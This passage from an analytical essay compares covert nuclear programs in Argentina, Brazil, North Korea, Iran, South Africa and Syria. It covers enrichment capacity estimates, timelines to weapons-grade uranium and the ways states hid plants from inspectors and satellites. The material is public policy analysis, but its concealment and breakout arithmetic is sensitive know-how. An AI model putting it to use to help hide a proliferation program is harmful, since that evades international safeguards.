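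The news surprised Washington. The CIA's *Implications of Argentina's Uranium Enrichment Capability* (1983) acknowledges there had been no earlier sign that Argentina was seriously considering a diffusion plant. Argentina had prepared the announcement carefully. President Bignone, the last military ruler, wrote to Brazil's president in advance, and the director of the IAEA toured the pilot plant six days after the announcement. But the CIA did not expect Argentina to accept regular inspections.

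The timing suggests that the announcement was meant to protect the program's funding. Raúl Alfonsín, the newly elected civilian president, was due to take office on December 10, and his advisers had said that nuclear energy would get a lower priority. The CIA believed that nuclear officials wanted to persuade him to keep funding the program. Disclosing the plant allowed them to seek public support, and the Argentine press praised it.

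Going public did not make foreign equipment easier to buy. The CIA expected the United States and Canada to find further cooperation difficult or impossible. The most likely exception was West Germany, where Argentina hoped to get help. The CIA also doubted that Argentina could afford to finish the larger plant on time. World Nuclear News' *Argentina inaugurates enrichment plant* (2015) says Pilcaniyeu ran only until 1989, but the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Argentina halts operations of the Pilcaniyeu enrichment facility* (2018) dates the shutdown to 1996. The government reopened the plant in 2015 and had suspended work again by 2018.

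### Brazil's navy program

Brazil kept its program officially secret for almost nine years, but foreign intelligence agencies and the public knew a good deal about it before the secrecy ended. In 1975 West Germany agreed to supply Brazil with reactors and enrichment technology under international safeguards, but it would not transfer the technology for making uranium hexafluoride. In 1978 Brazil's military government started a second program outside safeguards, as Patti recounts in *Origins and Evolution of the Brazilian Nuclear Program (1947-2011)*. According to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil's Nuclear History*, the generals also suspected that the jet-nozzle enrichment process the Germans were selling would make money for the Germans but enrich little uranium.

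Brazil's navy developed centrifuges at IPEN, a nuclear research institute in São Paulo. It built the first machine in 1981 and had nine by 1984, according to NTI. The program was less self-reliant than Brazil later claimed. The Wilson Center's *Brazilian Nuclear Cooperation with the People's Republic of China* describes black-market purchases of materials and know-how. It also reports that Brazil sent its own uranium hexafluoride to China for enrichment and got it back in a container supposedly full of porcelain.

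Patti writes that the secret program became public after military rule ended in March 1985. The American estimate of December 1985 described enrichment projects at IPEN and in the navy. But President José Sarney did not announce that Brazil had mastered enrichment until September 4, 1987. He told Alfonsín first, and a cable from the Brazilian Embassy in Buenos Aires (1987) contains Alfonsín's friendly reply.

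Sarney chose the date, and rivalry with Argentina probably helped him decide. The American estimate had concluded that Argentina's 1983 announcement greatly spurred the Brazilians. In July 1987 Alfonsín showed Sarney around Pilcaniyeu. Sarney told Fleck in a newspaper interview, *Argentina estava dez anos à frente na questão nuclear, diz ex-presidente*, that he came away thinking Argentina was ten years ahead. He made his own announcement less than ten weeks after the visit.

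One person interviewed for the Wilson Center's research called Sarney's announcement a bluff and said that China had produced all of Brazil's enriched uranium. That seems unlikely, because IPEN had reportedly made several kilograms of uranium enriched to 1.2%, and by the separative work formula each kilogram takes only about half an SWU. Nine machines as productive as Iran's could have made that much within a year.

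Brazil's program expanded slowly even in the open, so secrecy had not been the main thing keeping it small. Brazil opened a pilot plant at Iperó in 1988 and merged the secret program with the safeguarded one in 1989. *The Military Program in Brazil* notes that by 1991 the government had agreed to inspections of the formerly secret sites, while the military's role in nuclear technology hardly changed. Work on an industrial plant using the navy's centrifuges began only in 2004, seventeen years after the announcement. Patti blames the weak economy for slowing the nuclear program in the 1980s and 1990s, and Dalaqua, who has studied the politics of Brazil's centrifuges, stresses its fluctuating funding.

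### North Korea's centrifuge hall

North Korea kept hiding its enrichment work after the pilot stage. Officials denied having any enrichment program on all of Hecker's first six trips to the country. In September 2009 they told the United Nations that experimental enrichment had succeeded, and Hecker expected to see a few small cascades on his next visit. On November 12, 2010, they showed him and two Stanford colleagues a hall of 2,000 centrifuges at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear site.

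The engineers said the plant could do 8,000 SWU a year, enough for about 40 kg of weapons-grade uranium, but Hecker could not confirm that it was running. Senior officials had deliberately decided to disclose it. The chief process engineer said his team had not wanted to show the hall but had orders to do so. Hecker did not know why the leadership chose that moment.

The hosts said they had started construction in April 2009, about nineteen months earlier. They had put the centrifuges in a former fuel fabrication building that Hecker had visited in February 2008. Outside analysts watched Yongbyon by satellite and had spotted a new reactor there, but nobody had noticed the enrichment plant. There was little to see from above once the machines were inside an existing building. The Office of Technology Assessment's figures imply that a centrifuge plant of that capacity needs only about 100 to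 200 kW.

This weakens the argument that a state must give up secrecy when it expands. The argument holds for gaseous diffusion, because of the power it needs, and for a plant as large as the one planned at Natanz. But a hall of a few thousand centrifuges can stay hidden and enrich enough uranium for more than one bomb a year.

The speed of construction also suggests that North Korea had practiced somewhere else. Hecker wrote that cascades of this size normally take much longer to get running, and that Iran had needed about 20 years to reach that point. Albright and Brannan (2011), in *Disabling North Korea's Uranium Enrichment Program*, thought that if the engineers had told Hecker the truth, North Korea had apparently done better than Iran in less time and with a more advanced centrifuge. Hecker worried most that North Korea, while showing visitors this plant, was still hiding an equal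 or larger one that was set up to make bomb material at another site.

### Did Iran plan to go public?

Iran could argue that it had always meant to declare Natanz, because its original safeguards agreement required it to declare a new plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out in May 2003 that building Natanz unannounced was therefore not a violation in itself, as long as Iran had used no uranium there. Iran agreed only in February 2003 to a stricter rule that required notice as soon as it decided to build.

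Even without the exposure, the old rule would soon have required Iran to declare the pilot plant at Natanz. The deadline was 180 days before the first test with uranium, which puts it in late December 2002, about four months after the opposition group revealed the site. Iran missed that deadline, declaring the plant only about four months before the test. The exposure may have changed the schedule, so the late declaration does not prove that Iran would otherwise have broken the rule, but it does not support the claim that Iran was about to comply.

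The plant that was to supply Natanz is better evidence of a plan. In July 2000 Iran gave the IAEA design information for a conversion plant at Esfahan, which would make 200 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride a year. Iran said other countries would enrich it, but after declaring Natanz, it admitted that it had intended to enrich it at home. Inspectors had been checking the Esfahan plant since 2000 and would have expected to know where its product went. Iran could not easily have run 50,000 centrifuges without telling them, unless it built a second conversion plant in secret. It probably expected to declare Natanz eventually, and had settled on the plant's size before anyone exposed it.

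Iran does not seem to have planned to reveal Kalaye. In 2003 it told inspectors that the centrifuge program had begun in 1997 and relied on published information and computer simulations. It blamed leaking valves for the missing 1.9 kg of hexafluoride. In March it refused to open one of the workshop's buildings, saying nobody had the keys, and by August it had remodeled the premises. In October officials still said they had scrapped the old centrifuges, which were actually in storage elsewhere in Tehran.

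The open plant at Natanz helped expose the secret pilot work at Kalaye. The IAEA's centrifuge experts did not believe that anyone could have reached the stage they saw at Natanz without testing centrifuges with gas. Samples from both sites also contained particles of enriched uranium that did not match anything Iran had declared. Iran attributed the highly enriched particles to contaminated imported parts, but on October 21 it admitted that it had tested centrifuges with gas. A state that hides its pilot work and then declares an industrial plant has to explain how it learned to build one. The secrecy at Kalaye, which had seemed to do Iran little harm, later damaged its credibility badly and contributed to the demand that it suspend enrichment.

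Iran's atomic energy chief said that it had concealed the work because it feared wider sanctions. That motive is plausible, but it would have applied to Natanz as much as to Kalaye. Iran most likely intended to declare Natanz when it chose to, and lost control of the timing in August 2002. It had not given up secrecy, since it later built another enrichment plant, Fordow, in secret while inspectors were visiting Natanz.

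## Iran's Fordow plant and the cost of building underground

Fordow is a uranium enrichment plant in tunnels under a mountain about 20 km north of the Iranian city of Qom. Its halls lie under about 80 to 90 meters of rock. They have space for about 3,000 centrifuges, compared with the more than 50,000 that Iran planned for Natanz. Iran began building the plant in secret on an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base. Western governments exposed it in 2009, and the United States bombed it in June 2025.

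Iran spent years cutting into a mountain to house a small plant at Fordow, but only part of that effort belongs to the concealment premium. The rock protects the plant from bombs as well as hiding it, and Iran would have wanted that protection even if it had hidden nothing.

### From Al Ghadir to Fordow

In early 2018 Israel seized an archive of documents from Iran's nuclear weapons program. Albright, Pabian and Stricker (2019) concluded from the archive, in *The Fordow Enrichment Plant, aka Al Ghadir*, that Fordow began as the Al Ghadir project, part of the Amad Plan. Iran aimed under that plan, in the early 2000s, to build five nuclear weapons that missiles could carry. One photo in the archive, from 2004 or earlier, shows the support buildings outside the mountain, and the archive's tunnel diagrams match the entrances in satellite images.

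Under a draft order in the archive, Iran's civilian atomic energy organization would enrich uranium to 3%, and the Defense Ministry would then enrich it to more than 90% at Al Ghadir, making enough for one or two weapons a year. Much of the work of enrichment is in reaching the first few percent, so a plant that starts from 3% can make roughly three times as much weapons-grade uranium a year as the same plant starting from natural uranium.

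Iran says it only ever designed Fordow to produce low-enriched uranium, and the documents reached the public through Israel, which had an interest in the most damaging interpretation. The match between the diagrams and the tunnels is evidence that the documents are genuine, but not proof, because Fordow's location had been public since 2009. What inspectors saw when they first entered the plant, more than eight years before Israel seized the archive, is stronger evidence.

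### The disclosure of 2009

On September 25, 2009, President Obama, President Sarkozy of France and Prime Minister Brown of Britain announced that Iran was building a secret enrichment plant near Qom. Iran had told the IAEA about it four days earlier, after Western intelligence had found the site. Obama said the plant's size and configuration did not fit a peaceful program, although the United States said it did not know whether Iran had designed the plant to make weapons-grade uranium.

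Inspectors who arrived in late October found no centrifuges, but they could still learn from the pipes. One of the two halls had pipework for making low-enriched uranium, as Iran had declared. In the other, workers were cutting away rock to enlarge the area where uranium enters the cascades. They were also tearing out all the pipes, which were gone two weeks later. The Iranians said they had forgotten to paint the ceiling and needed bigger heating vessels.

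Several inspectors suspected that Iran had built the second hall to make weapons-grade uranium and was hurriedly converting it. Containers for highly enriched uranium must be small to prevent an accidental chain reaction, so a hall for weapons-grade material would have had a feed area too cramped for ordinary work. Albright and colleagues find this explanation the most convincing, though they acknowledge that some evidence contradicts it and that not everyone accepts it. The explanation fits the plan in the archive well.

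### When Iran had to declare the plant

Iran told the IAEA that it began building the plant in 2007 by converting a military tunnel. According to Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed* (2009), construction began between 2002 and 2004 and resumed in 2006. The archive supports a start as early as 2002. Iran's 2007 date may refer only to the final conversion, but if the Al Ghadir documents are genuine, the tunnels were intended for enrichment from the beginning.

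The date matters because of Code 3.1, the rule that also set the deadline for declaring Natanz. In 2003 Iran accepted the modified version, which requires a state to give notice when it decides to build a facility, rather than 180 days before nuclear material arrives. In March 2007, after the UN Security Council had imposed sanctions, Iran told the IAEA that it would return to the original version. The IAEA answered that Iran could not change the arrangement on its own.

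If Iran was right about both the rule and the date, it declared Fordow in time. American intelligence expected enrichment to begin in 2010 at the earliest, and the 180 days after Iran's letter ended in late March of that year. But if work resumed in 2006, Iran was building the plant while it still accepted the stricter rule, so it broke that rule however its obligations are interpreted. It was also defying the Security Council, which had ordered it to suspend all enrichment work.

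The original rule suits a state that wants to build in secret, as Natanz had already shown. Iran resumed applying the modified rule under its 2015 nuclear deal with the major powers, but stopped on February 23, 2021. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) describes Iran as the only state with significant nuclear activities and a full safeguards agreement that does not apply the modified rule.

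### Too small for fuel, but perhaps not for bombs

In late 2009 two analysts at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) argued that Fordow made little sense for either of its possible purposes. It was certainly too small to make reactor fuel. The centrifuges at Natanz were then averaging about half a separative work unit (SWU) a year each, so Fordow's 3,000 would do about 1,500 SWU a year. A large power reactor needs more than 100,000 SWU a year, so Fordow would have taken more than 65 years to enrich one year's fuel.

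*Figuring Out Fordow*, the FAS analysis, also judged the plant too small to be of much use for weapons. It said that IAEA data showed Iran's centrifuges performing at only 20–25% of the level one might expect, and that most published estimates relied on hearsay or Iranian boasts. The Institute for Science and International Security replied that Fordow could make up to twice as much weapons-grade uranium as FAS had calculated. American officials said the plant could make enough for one or two bombs a year.

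Iran Watch's *Fordow's Nuclear Potential* (2009) shows why the estimates differed so much. The table gives the time 3,000 of Iran's existing centrifuges would need to enrich enough uranium for a first bomb, assuming 16 kg of highly enriched uranium per bomb.

| Output per centrifuge | Starting from natural uranium | Starting from 3.5% enriched uranium |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 SWU a year (the rate at Natanz in 2009) | About 2 years | About 7 months |
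| 1 SWU a year | About 13 months | 3–4 months |
| 2 SWU a year (estimated capacity) | About 6 months | About 7 weeks |

The slowest case takes about fifteen times as long as the fastest. Using the IAEA's benchmark of 25 kg for the size of the bomb raises the first estimate from two years to more than three. The official American figure required either centrifuges four times as productive as Iran's or uranium that Iran had already partly enriched.

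FAS suggested that Iran had meant Fordow to be one of several secret plants, and that the others had escaped discovery. The Wisconsin Project, which runs Iran Watch, also thought Fordow could be part of a wider network. Iran assured the IAEA that it was not building or running any other undeclared nuclear site. Then, within days of the first FAS article, it announced that it would build ten more enrichment plants, which the FAS analysts took as support for their explanation.

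The archive suggests another explanation for the plant's small size, one that doesn't require a network of similar plants. The plant could be small if it only finished enriching uranium from elsewhere. At the poor rate of 2009, 3,000 centrifuges fed with 3.5% enriched uranium would make nearly two bombs' worth a year, within the range the Amad planners wanted. If the original design had about as many centrifuges, Iran did not give up any planned output by putting the plant in a mountain.

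Such a plant needs a supply of low-enriched uranium, and Iran's main stock was at Natanz, where inspectors would soon have noticed if any went missing. Other governments would then have had between seven weeks and seven months to stop Iran from enriching enough uranium for its first bomb. To finish in that time, Iran would have needed a plant that its enemies could not find or could not destroy.

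### What the mountain cost

Delay was the clearest drawback of building at Fordow. Iran started work at Natanz in 2001 and at Fordow perhaps a year later. By September 2009 it had installed 8,300 centrifuges at Natanz and none at Fordow. The main halls at Natanz are also underground, but builders dug them from the surface and covered them over, which is much simpler than tunnelling into a mountain.

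Building underground does not explain the whole difference. Iran reorganized the weapons program in 2003, transferred the site to a different organization and apparently stopped construction for a time. It probably also gave Natanz priority for new centrifuges, because it was already running that plant openly. The excavation may have been fairly routine for a country with so many military tunnels.

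A plant inside a mountain is also hard to change. Above ground, for example, Iran could have made room for the enlarged feed area of 2009 by moving a wall. Adding a hall would have required excavation, leaving piles of rock outside that satellites could photograph. The easiest way to get more from a fixed space is to install better centrifuges. Iran Watch estimated that a more advanced type could do about 4 SWU a year, so the same 3,000 places would yield 12,000 SWU a year, eight times as much as with Iran's existing machines. But in 2009 there was no evidence that Iran could make that type in bulk.

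Underground halls also need air and cooling, which require shafts to the surface. Depth made ventilation more expensive at Dimona. At Fordow, the shafts also left openings in the rock above the plant. Iran covered these openings with concrete pads before the 2025 war, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Update on Iran's Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant*.

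### Hiding and hardening

Deep tunnels help hide a plant and help protect it if an enemy finds it, so we can't tell from the tunnels alone how much Iran was spending on secrecy and how much on protection.

North Korea hid 2,000 centrifuges in an existing building at Yongbyon, so Iran did not need a mountain just to hide 3,000. Tunnelling is more conspicuous than using an existing building, because it involves new roads, guarded entrances and heaps of spoil. Rock mainly hides what a site is for, since outsiders who see the entrances may mistake it for another missile base.

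In October 2009 Iran told the IAEA that it had chosen Fordow as a protected backup, so that enrichment could continue if someone bombed Natanz. Iran had just been forced to admit that the plant existed, so it had a motive to offer a defensive explanation, but its later decisions make that explanation more credible.

After 2009 the plant inside the mountain was no longer secret, yet Iran used it for some of its most sensitive enrichment. It began enriching uranium to 20% there in the winter of 2011–12. The 2015 deal stopped enrichment at Fordow, but American and allied negotiators could not get Iran to close the site. Iran resumed enrichment there in 2019, returned to 20% in January 2021 and began enriching to 60% in November 2022.

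Meanwhile Iran was installing better centrifuges. According to an IAEA report quoted by Crisis Group, a conflict research organization, Iran was producing uranium enriched to 20% at Fordow with a single cascade of 166 advanced centrifuges, and had installed another 94 that were not yet running. The IAEA inspected the plant regularly in these years, but in another report that Crisis Group quotes, the agency complained that Iran had changed its enrichment work there without telling it in advance. Iran said that an inspector had made a mistake.

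Iran might have kept using the Fordow tunnels even if it had dug them only for secrecy, because it had already paid for them. Its next deep site is better evidence of why it builds underground. In 2020 Iran announced that it was building a centrifuge assembly plant inside a mountain near Natanz, known abroad as Pickaxe Mountain. Since Iran announced the plant, it was not tunneling there mainly to keep the location secret. Iran would probably have put sensitive enrichment under rock in an open program too, because Israel had bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 even though it was declared. If so, most of the extra cost of building Fordow under rock was for protection, and much less of it was for concealment.

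Secrecy itself did cause Iran some problems at Fordow. After the plant was exposed, Iran had to rip out and rebuild one of the halls. The plant was meant to give Iran the option of making weapons-grade uranium in secret, and it lost that option. The discovery also made Iran's later assurances about undeclared sites harder to believe.

### The strikes of June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on June 13, 2025, and the United States joined on June 22. American B-2 bombers dropped 12 GBU-57s, the largest conventional penetrating bombs, on Fordow and two on Natanz. Each bomb weighs 30,000 pounds and can reportedly go through 60 meters of ground before it explodes, which would not have been enough to reach Fordow's halls directly.

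The bombers aimed at Fordow's ventilation shafts. General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the bombs entered through shafts at two points, according to JNS's *Iran trying to regain access to bombed Fordow nuclear site*. He added that the United States had spent 15 years developing the weapon for this mission. In *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Bermudez (2026) infers from the precision of the attack that the United States and Israel knew a great deal about the plant and may have had blueprints. Israel had possessed diagrams of the tunnels since 2018.

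Hardening therefore depended partly on secrecy, because an enemy who knows where the air shafts are does not have to break through the whole mountain. Fordow's location had become known in 2009, and at some point its layout did too.

Nobody has independently inspected the damage. In September 2025 the IAEA said it expected Fordow had suffered "very significant damage." In *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*, Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso examined satellite images from that November. Iran had filled in the bomb holes, and soil still blocked the tunnel entrances. A crane had stood briefly near one of the shafts in the summer, probably for a damage survey, but little had happened since. Iran would have to repair or replace the ventilation system before the plant could run again.

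The same institute concluded that the attacks had knocked out all of the nearly 22,000 centrifuges installed at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). That conclusion is plausible, but it rests on reports that the IAEA wrote without access to the centrifuge halls.

Building inside a mountain still helped protect Fordow. A single Israeli raid destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor before it ever started up. Fordow survived for almost sixteen years after its exposure, and attacking it took a bomb that only the American B-2 can deliver. Diplomacy also helped protect the plant, especially while the 2015 deal was in force, so the mountain was only part of the reason it survived that long.

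### Fordow since the strikes

Inspectors have not returned to Fordow. In February 2026 the IAEA saw signs of activity there and at Natanz in satellite images but could not tell its purpose, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended all uranium enrichment*. On February 28 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The IAEA listed damage from these attacks at Natanz, near the Bushehr power reactor and at a heavy water plant, but none at Fordow. In July Ynet's *Iran's 'insurance policy'?* (2026) described little movement at any of the three bombed enrichment sites.

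In November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" IAEA inspectors. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reports that the agency's only inspections in the previous quarter were at Bushehr, which was undamaged.

The more urgent question is where Iran's enriched uranium is. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% when the war began in June 2025, and the agency has not been able to check any of it since. By the agency's benchmark, that is enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade is already done by the time it reaches 60%, so a plant far smaller than Fordow could do the rest. A smaller plant would also be easier to hide and need less rock to cover it.

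Iran may have another underground enrichment plant. On June 12, 2025, it declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. Under Modified Code 3.1, they would have had much more than a day's notice of the plant. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel network that American cruise missiles hit in 2025.

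### Pickaxe Mountain

Neither Israel nor the United States visibly attacked Pickaxe Mountain, a little over a mile from Natanz, in June 2025, and construction there has continued. *Iran Continues Work at Key Nuclear Site, Violating U.S.-Iran Agreement* (2026) reports that Iran still describes the site as a centrifuge factory, but that Western intelligence agencies suspect it is also building an undeclared enrichment plant there. The report's publisher, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, is a Washington think tank that has long campaigned for a hard line on Iran. The halls seem large enough for either use. The IAEA has asked for information and access, but Iran has reportedly never replied (CP24, *Surge in construction at suspected Iran nuclear site*, 2026).

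FDD says the site is deeper than Fordow, which is possible but not established. Most accounts put Fordow at least 80 meters down, and some published estimates put the site at 80 to 100 meters. Bermudez points out that these estimates depend on the volume of rock Iran has removed. That volume is a poor guide to depth, because a tunnel produces about the same amount of rock whether it runs upward, downward or level.

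Satellite images show more road activity in 2026 than in any earlier year that Bermudez examined. Iran raised and reinforced the tunnel entrances, paved the roads and cleared away spoil. The work continued at a high rate after June 17, 2026, when Iran signed a memorandum with the United States promising to keep its nuclear program as it was. Israeli intelligence has reportedly claimed that Iran moved centrifuges into the mountain. The images don't show whether it did, but with so much construction under way, Iran is probably not enriching uranium there yet.

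Iran has fortified Pickaxe Mountain at the expense of hiding it, since every new wall and road draws attention to the site. It has also strengthened a second set of tunnels nearby, dug in 2007, whose purpose it has never explained. Albright and colleagues suspect that Iran may have moved enriched uranium into them during the war. As with Dimona in the 1960s, outsiders know where the site is but can only guess what is inside.

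So far the United States has threatened Pickaxe Mountain without attacking it. President Trump said in July 2026 that American forces would hit the area "pretty soon," but they apparently did not. On November 26 he said that they would definitely hit it if the United States resumed large-scale strikes. He added that the United States had seen no "real activity" there recently (Cook, 2026, *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat*).

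The hesitation may be partly technical. Even the GBU-57 might not destroy the halls, the United States has few of these bombs left, and Iran has probably learned from what happened to Fordow's air shafts. American forces could collapse the entrances with cruise missiles, as they did at Isfahan, but Iran could dig them out again. A Pentagon agency has been hurrying to test munitions that may penetrate deeper, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran's Pickaxe mountain tests limits of Trump's military options* (2026).

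Iran is also digging elsewhere. In November 2026 the Institute for Science and International Security published images of a new tunnel site near Behjatabad, halfway between Isfahan and Pickaxe Mountain. Work was first visible there in December 2025, and by late November 2026 the site had at least four active tunnel entrances, several checkpoints and a perimeter wall. The institute could not rule out a nuclear purpose. Sam Lair of the Foreign Policy Research Institute told Cook that the site looked like other Iranian missile bases, but that it was too early to be sure.

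## South Africa and Syria: one hidden program completed, one destroyed

Defectors, foreign spies and exiles exposed the nuclear programs of Iraq, Libya and Iran. South Africa revealed its own in March 1993, when President F. W. de Klerk told parliament that the country had built six nuclear weapons and had already dismantled them. Syria had almost finished a reactor for making plutonium when Israel bombed it in September 2007, and Bashar al-Assad's government never admitted that the building was a reactor.

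South Africa publicly announced its uranium enrichment plant and hid only the plant's military purpose, while Syria hid an entire reactor. South Africa's approach needed much less concealment, but it worked only because the country had no obligation to admit inspectors.

### Valindaba

In 1970 Prime Minister John Vorster announced that South African scientists had developed their own way to enrich uranium and would build a pilot plant. The Y-plant, as it was called, stood next to the Pelindaba research center near Pretoria, at a site named Valindaba. According to the Nuclear Museum, the name is a Zulu word meaning "about this we do not speak at all." Outsiders discussed the plant openly. A pamphlet bearing the name of the United Nations Special Committee against Apartheid had sections on the plant's equipment suppliers and on material for nuclear weapons.

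Vorster approved the weapons program in 1974, the year the first stages of the plant began working. A known civilian plant is very good cover for such a program because it accounts for the power lines, uranium deliveries, foreign equipment and large staff. The government has to hide only how highly the plant enriches its uranium and where the product goes, and outsiders cannot see either. Inspectors could have measured both, but South Africa had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and refused to put the plant under safeguards.

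The civilian explanation was also partly true. The United States stopped supplying fuel for South Africa's research reactor, Safari-1, in 1975, and by 1977 the operators had cut its power from 20 to 5 megawatts to make their fuel last. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the Y-plant later made fuel for Safari-1 and some for the Koeberg nuclear power station. The weapons work needed far fewer people than the plant did. Armscor, the state arms company, did most of that work at a site outside Pretoria with at most a few hundred staff.

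### What the Y-plant used and produced

The South African process spins a mixture of uranium gas and hydrogen at nearly the speed of sound inside a fixed tube. The heavier uranium-238 moves toward the outside, as in a centrifuge. Because the tube doesn't spin, South African engineers avoided the fragile rotors that gave Iraq and Libya so much trouble. They still needed a lot of trial and error, and first enriched uranium in the laboratory in 1967, as the Nuclear Weapon Archive recounts.

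This simpler method needed far more electricity than centrifuges. According to the archive, the plant's real capacity was closer to 10,000 SWU a year than to 20,000. By the Office of Technology Assessment's figures for aerodynamic methods, 10,000 SWU a year would take 4 to 5 MW of steady power. Centrifuges could do the same work with 0.1 to 0.2 MW.

The plant also used a lot of uranium. Its waste still contained about 0.46% uranium-235, compared with 0.7% in natural uranium. By the separative work formula, a plant run this way needs about 370 kg of natural uranium for each kilogram of weapons-grade product, compared with about 225 kg for a plant with waste at 0.3%, but does about a sixth less separative work. This was a sensible trade for South Africa, which had little enrichment capacity but plenty of uranium. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *South Africa's Nuclear-Related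 Facilities* shows that several of the country's gold mines produced uranium as a by-product.

The Y-plant could have made roughly 60 to 90 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year if it had run only for weapons. The Institute for Science and International Security estimates that the program could produce one or two weapons a year at its peak. Actual production was slower. The plant began making highly enriched uranium in 1978, an accident in 1979 shut it for almost two years, and some of its capacity went to reactor fuel. The government also decided in 1985 to stop at seven weapons. The arsenal was therefore small partly by political choice, so its size does not show how much output South Africa lost to secrecy.

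South African officials later put the cost of the weapons program at roughly 700 to 800 million rand, or a few hundred million dollars at the exchange rates of the time. Even the lowest estimate for Iraq's program, which never produced a weapon, is higher. But the South African figure depends on how one divides the Y-plant's cost between the bomb and reactor fuel, and a government could make its bomb look cheap by assigning most of that cost to the fuel.

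### Secrecy or isolation?

Secrecy doesn't explain why South Africa used such a wasteful process. Its scientists had the process working in the laboratory seven years before Vorster approved the weapons program. The government also announced the plant, so it didn't need a method that was easy to hide. The National Interest's *How South Africa Built Nuclear Weapons (And Then Gave Them Up)* argues that the apartheid government cared little about cost compared with autonomy. The Nuclear Weapon Archive describes both military and commercial motives, including concern about relying on foreign enriched uranium.

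That concern turned out to be justified, but South Africa helped to bring the trouble on itself. The United States cut off the reactor fuel largely because South Africa was enriching uranium without allowing inspections, which would have exposed its weapons work. The loss was a consequence of seeking the bomb at all and is not part of the concealment premium, because an openly declared weapons program would also have lost the fuel, and probably sooner. Other losses came from sanctions over apartheid, which South Africa would have faced even if it had never enriched any uranium.

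South Africa did lose its test site because it needed to keep the program secret. By mid-1977 engineers had drilled two deep shafts at Vastrap, a military range in the Kalahari Desert. A Soviet satellite photographed the site, Moscow alerted Washington in August, and American images confirmed the find. South Africa abandoned the site under pressure from both superpowers and several European governments. It had a civilian explanation for its enrichment plant but no convincing one for the shafts. When Armscor went back to inspect one of the shafts in the late 1980s, it first put up a large shed to hide the work.

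Losing the site did not delay the first bomb, because the Y-plant had not yet produced any HEU and the engineers had planned to begin with a trial that used none. South Africa had also chosen a simple design like the Hiroshima bomb's, which the United States had used without testing it first. The design needed more HEU than an advanced one, so producing enough for each weapon took longer. However, South Africa chose it before losing the site, and its simplicity would have been an advantage in an open program too.

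After 1977, other governments had good reason to believe that South Africa wanted a bomb. MIT reports that Pik Botha, the foreign minister, told American leaders in 1981 that the country's nuclear "capacities" were expanding. South Africa still kept secret whether it had finished any weapons, and how many. De Klerk ended the program after taking office in 1989. The Y-plant closed in 1990, and workers took apart the six weapons and an unfinished seventh. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, but for another 20 months it hid that it had ever had the weapons.

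### A disguised reactor at Al Kibar

Syria began building its reactor around 2001, near the village of Al Kibar in the eastern desert, about 800 meters from the Euphrates. American intelligence officials described it in April 2008 in *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008). The reactor closely resembled the North Korean one at Yongbyon, and senior North Koreans from there had visited Syria several times before construction began. The officials believed that North Korea helped Syria for cash, but would not say how much Syria paid.

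CIA director Michael Hayden estimated that Syria's Al Kibar reactor could have made enough plutonium for one or two weapons a year. Lewis, in *Hayden Sticks to Al Kibar Size Estimate*, doubted this because the CIA put Yongbyon's plutonium output at only about 6 kg a year. The IAEA's benchmark for a possible plutonium bomb is 8 kg, so one weapon a year is the more reasonable estimate.

Syria hid almost everything that makes a reactor recognizable from above. *Extensive Camouflage Dupes Experts* (2008), an article on a study by David Albright and Paul Brannan, describes large chambers tens of meters underground, beneath what looked like a small, shallow building. The table lists the main concealment measures and what Syria seems to have given up for each.

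| Measure | What it hid | What Syria gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Thin outer walls and a false roof | A profile like Yongbyon's | Very little |
| Much of the building below ground | The building's real size | Money and time for digging |
| Underground pipes to and from the river | The need for a cooling tower | A wider choice of sites |
| Ventilation openings low on the building and no tall stack | The need to vent a reactor | Safety for the workers |
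| No generating equipment | The signs of a power station | A few megawatts of electricity |
| No visible guards or air defenses | The site's importance | Protection against attack |

Some of these choices would also have made sense in an open program. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) notes that other reactors of this type are partly underground or have no cooling towers. A large river can carry off the heat as well as cooling towers can.

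Syria more clearly sacrificed safety for secrecy by leaving out the stack. A reactor of this type releases slightly radioactive carbon dioxide, and a tall stack disperses it away from the people below. Acton (2008), in *Syria's Short Stack*, had taken the lack of a stack as a sign that any reactor there must be far from complete. American experts thought Syria might have planned to push a pipe or small stack through the false roof once the reactor was running. Acton felt sorry for the people who would have worked there and wondered what other safety measures Syria had skipped.

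Hiding the reactor does not seem to have delayed it much. According to the American account, Syria built it in about six years, roughly as long as North Korea took to build the original at Yongbyon. A second reactor of the same design should have taken less time, so the disguise may have slowed construction somewhat, but Syria's inexperience could explain the lack of improvement just as well.

Syria also strictly limited who knew about its program. According to Al Majalla's *Inside Assad's nuclear secrets* (2026), which draws on the Israeli journalist Ronen Bergman, Mohammed Suleiman, the presidential adviser who ran the project, distrusted electronic communications and had motorcycle couriers carry sensitive papers in wax-sealed envelopes. A former director at Syria's military research center said that staff went to the site for specific tasks and learned nothing beyond their own fields.

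### Three dozen photographs

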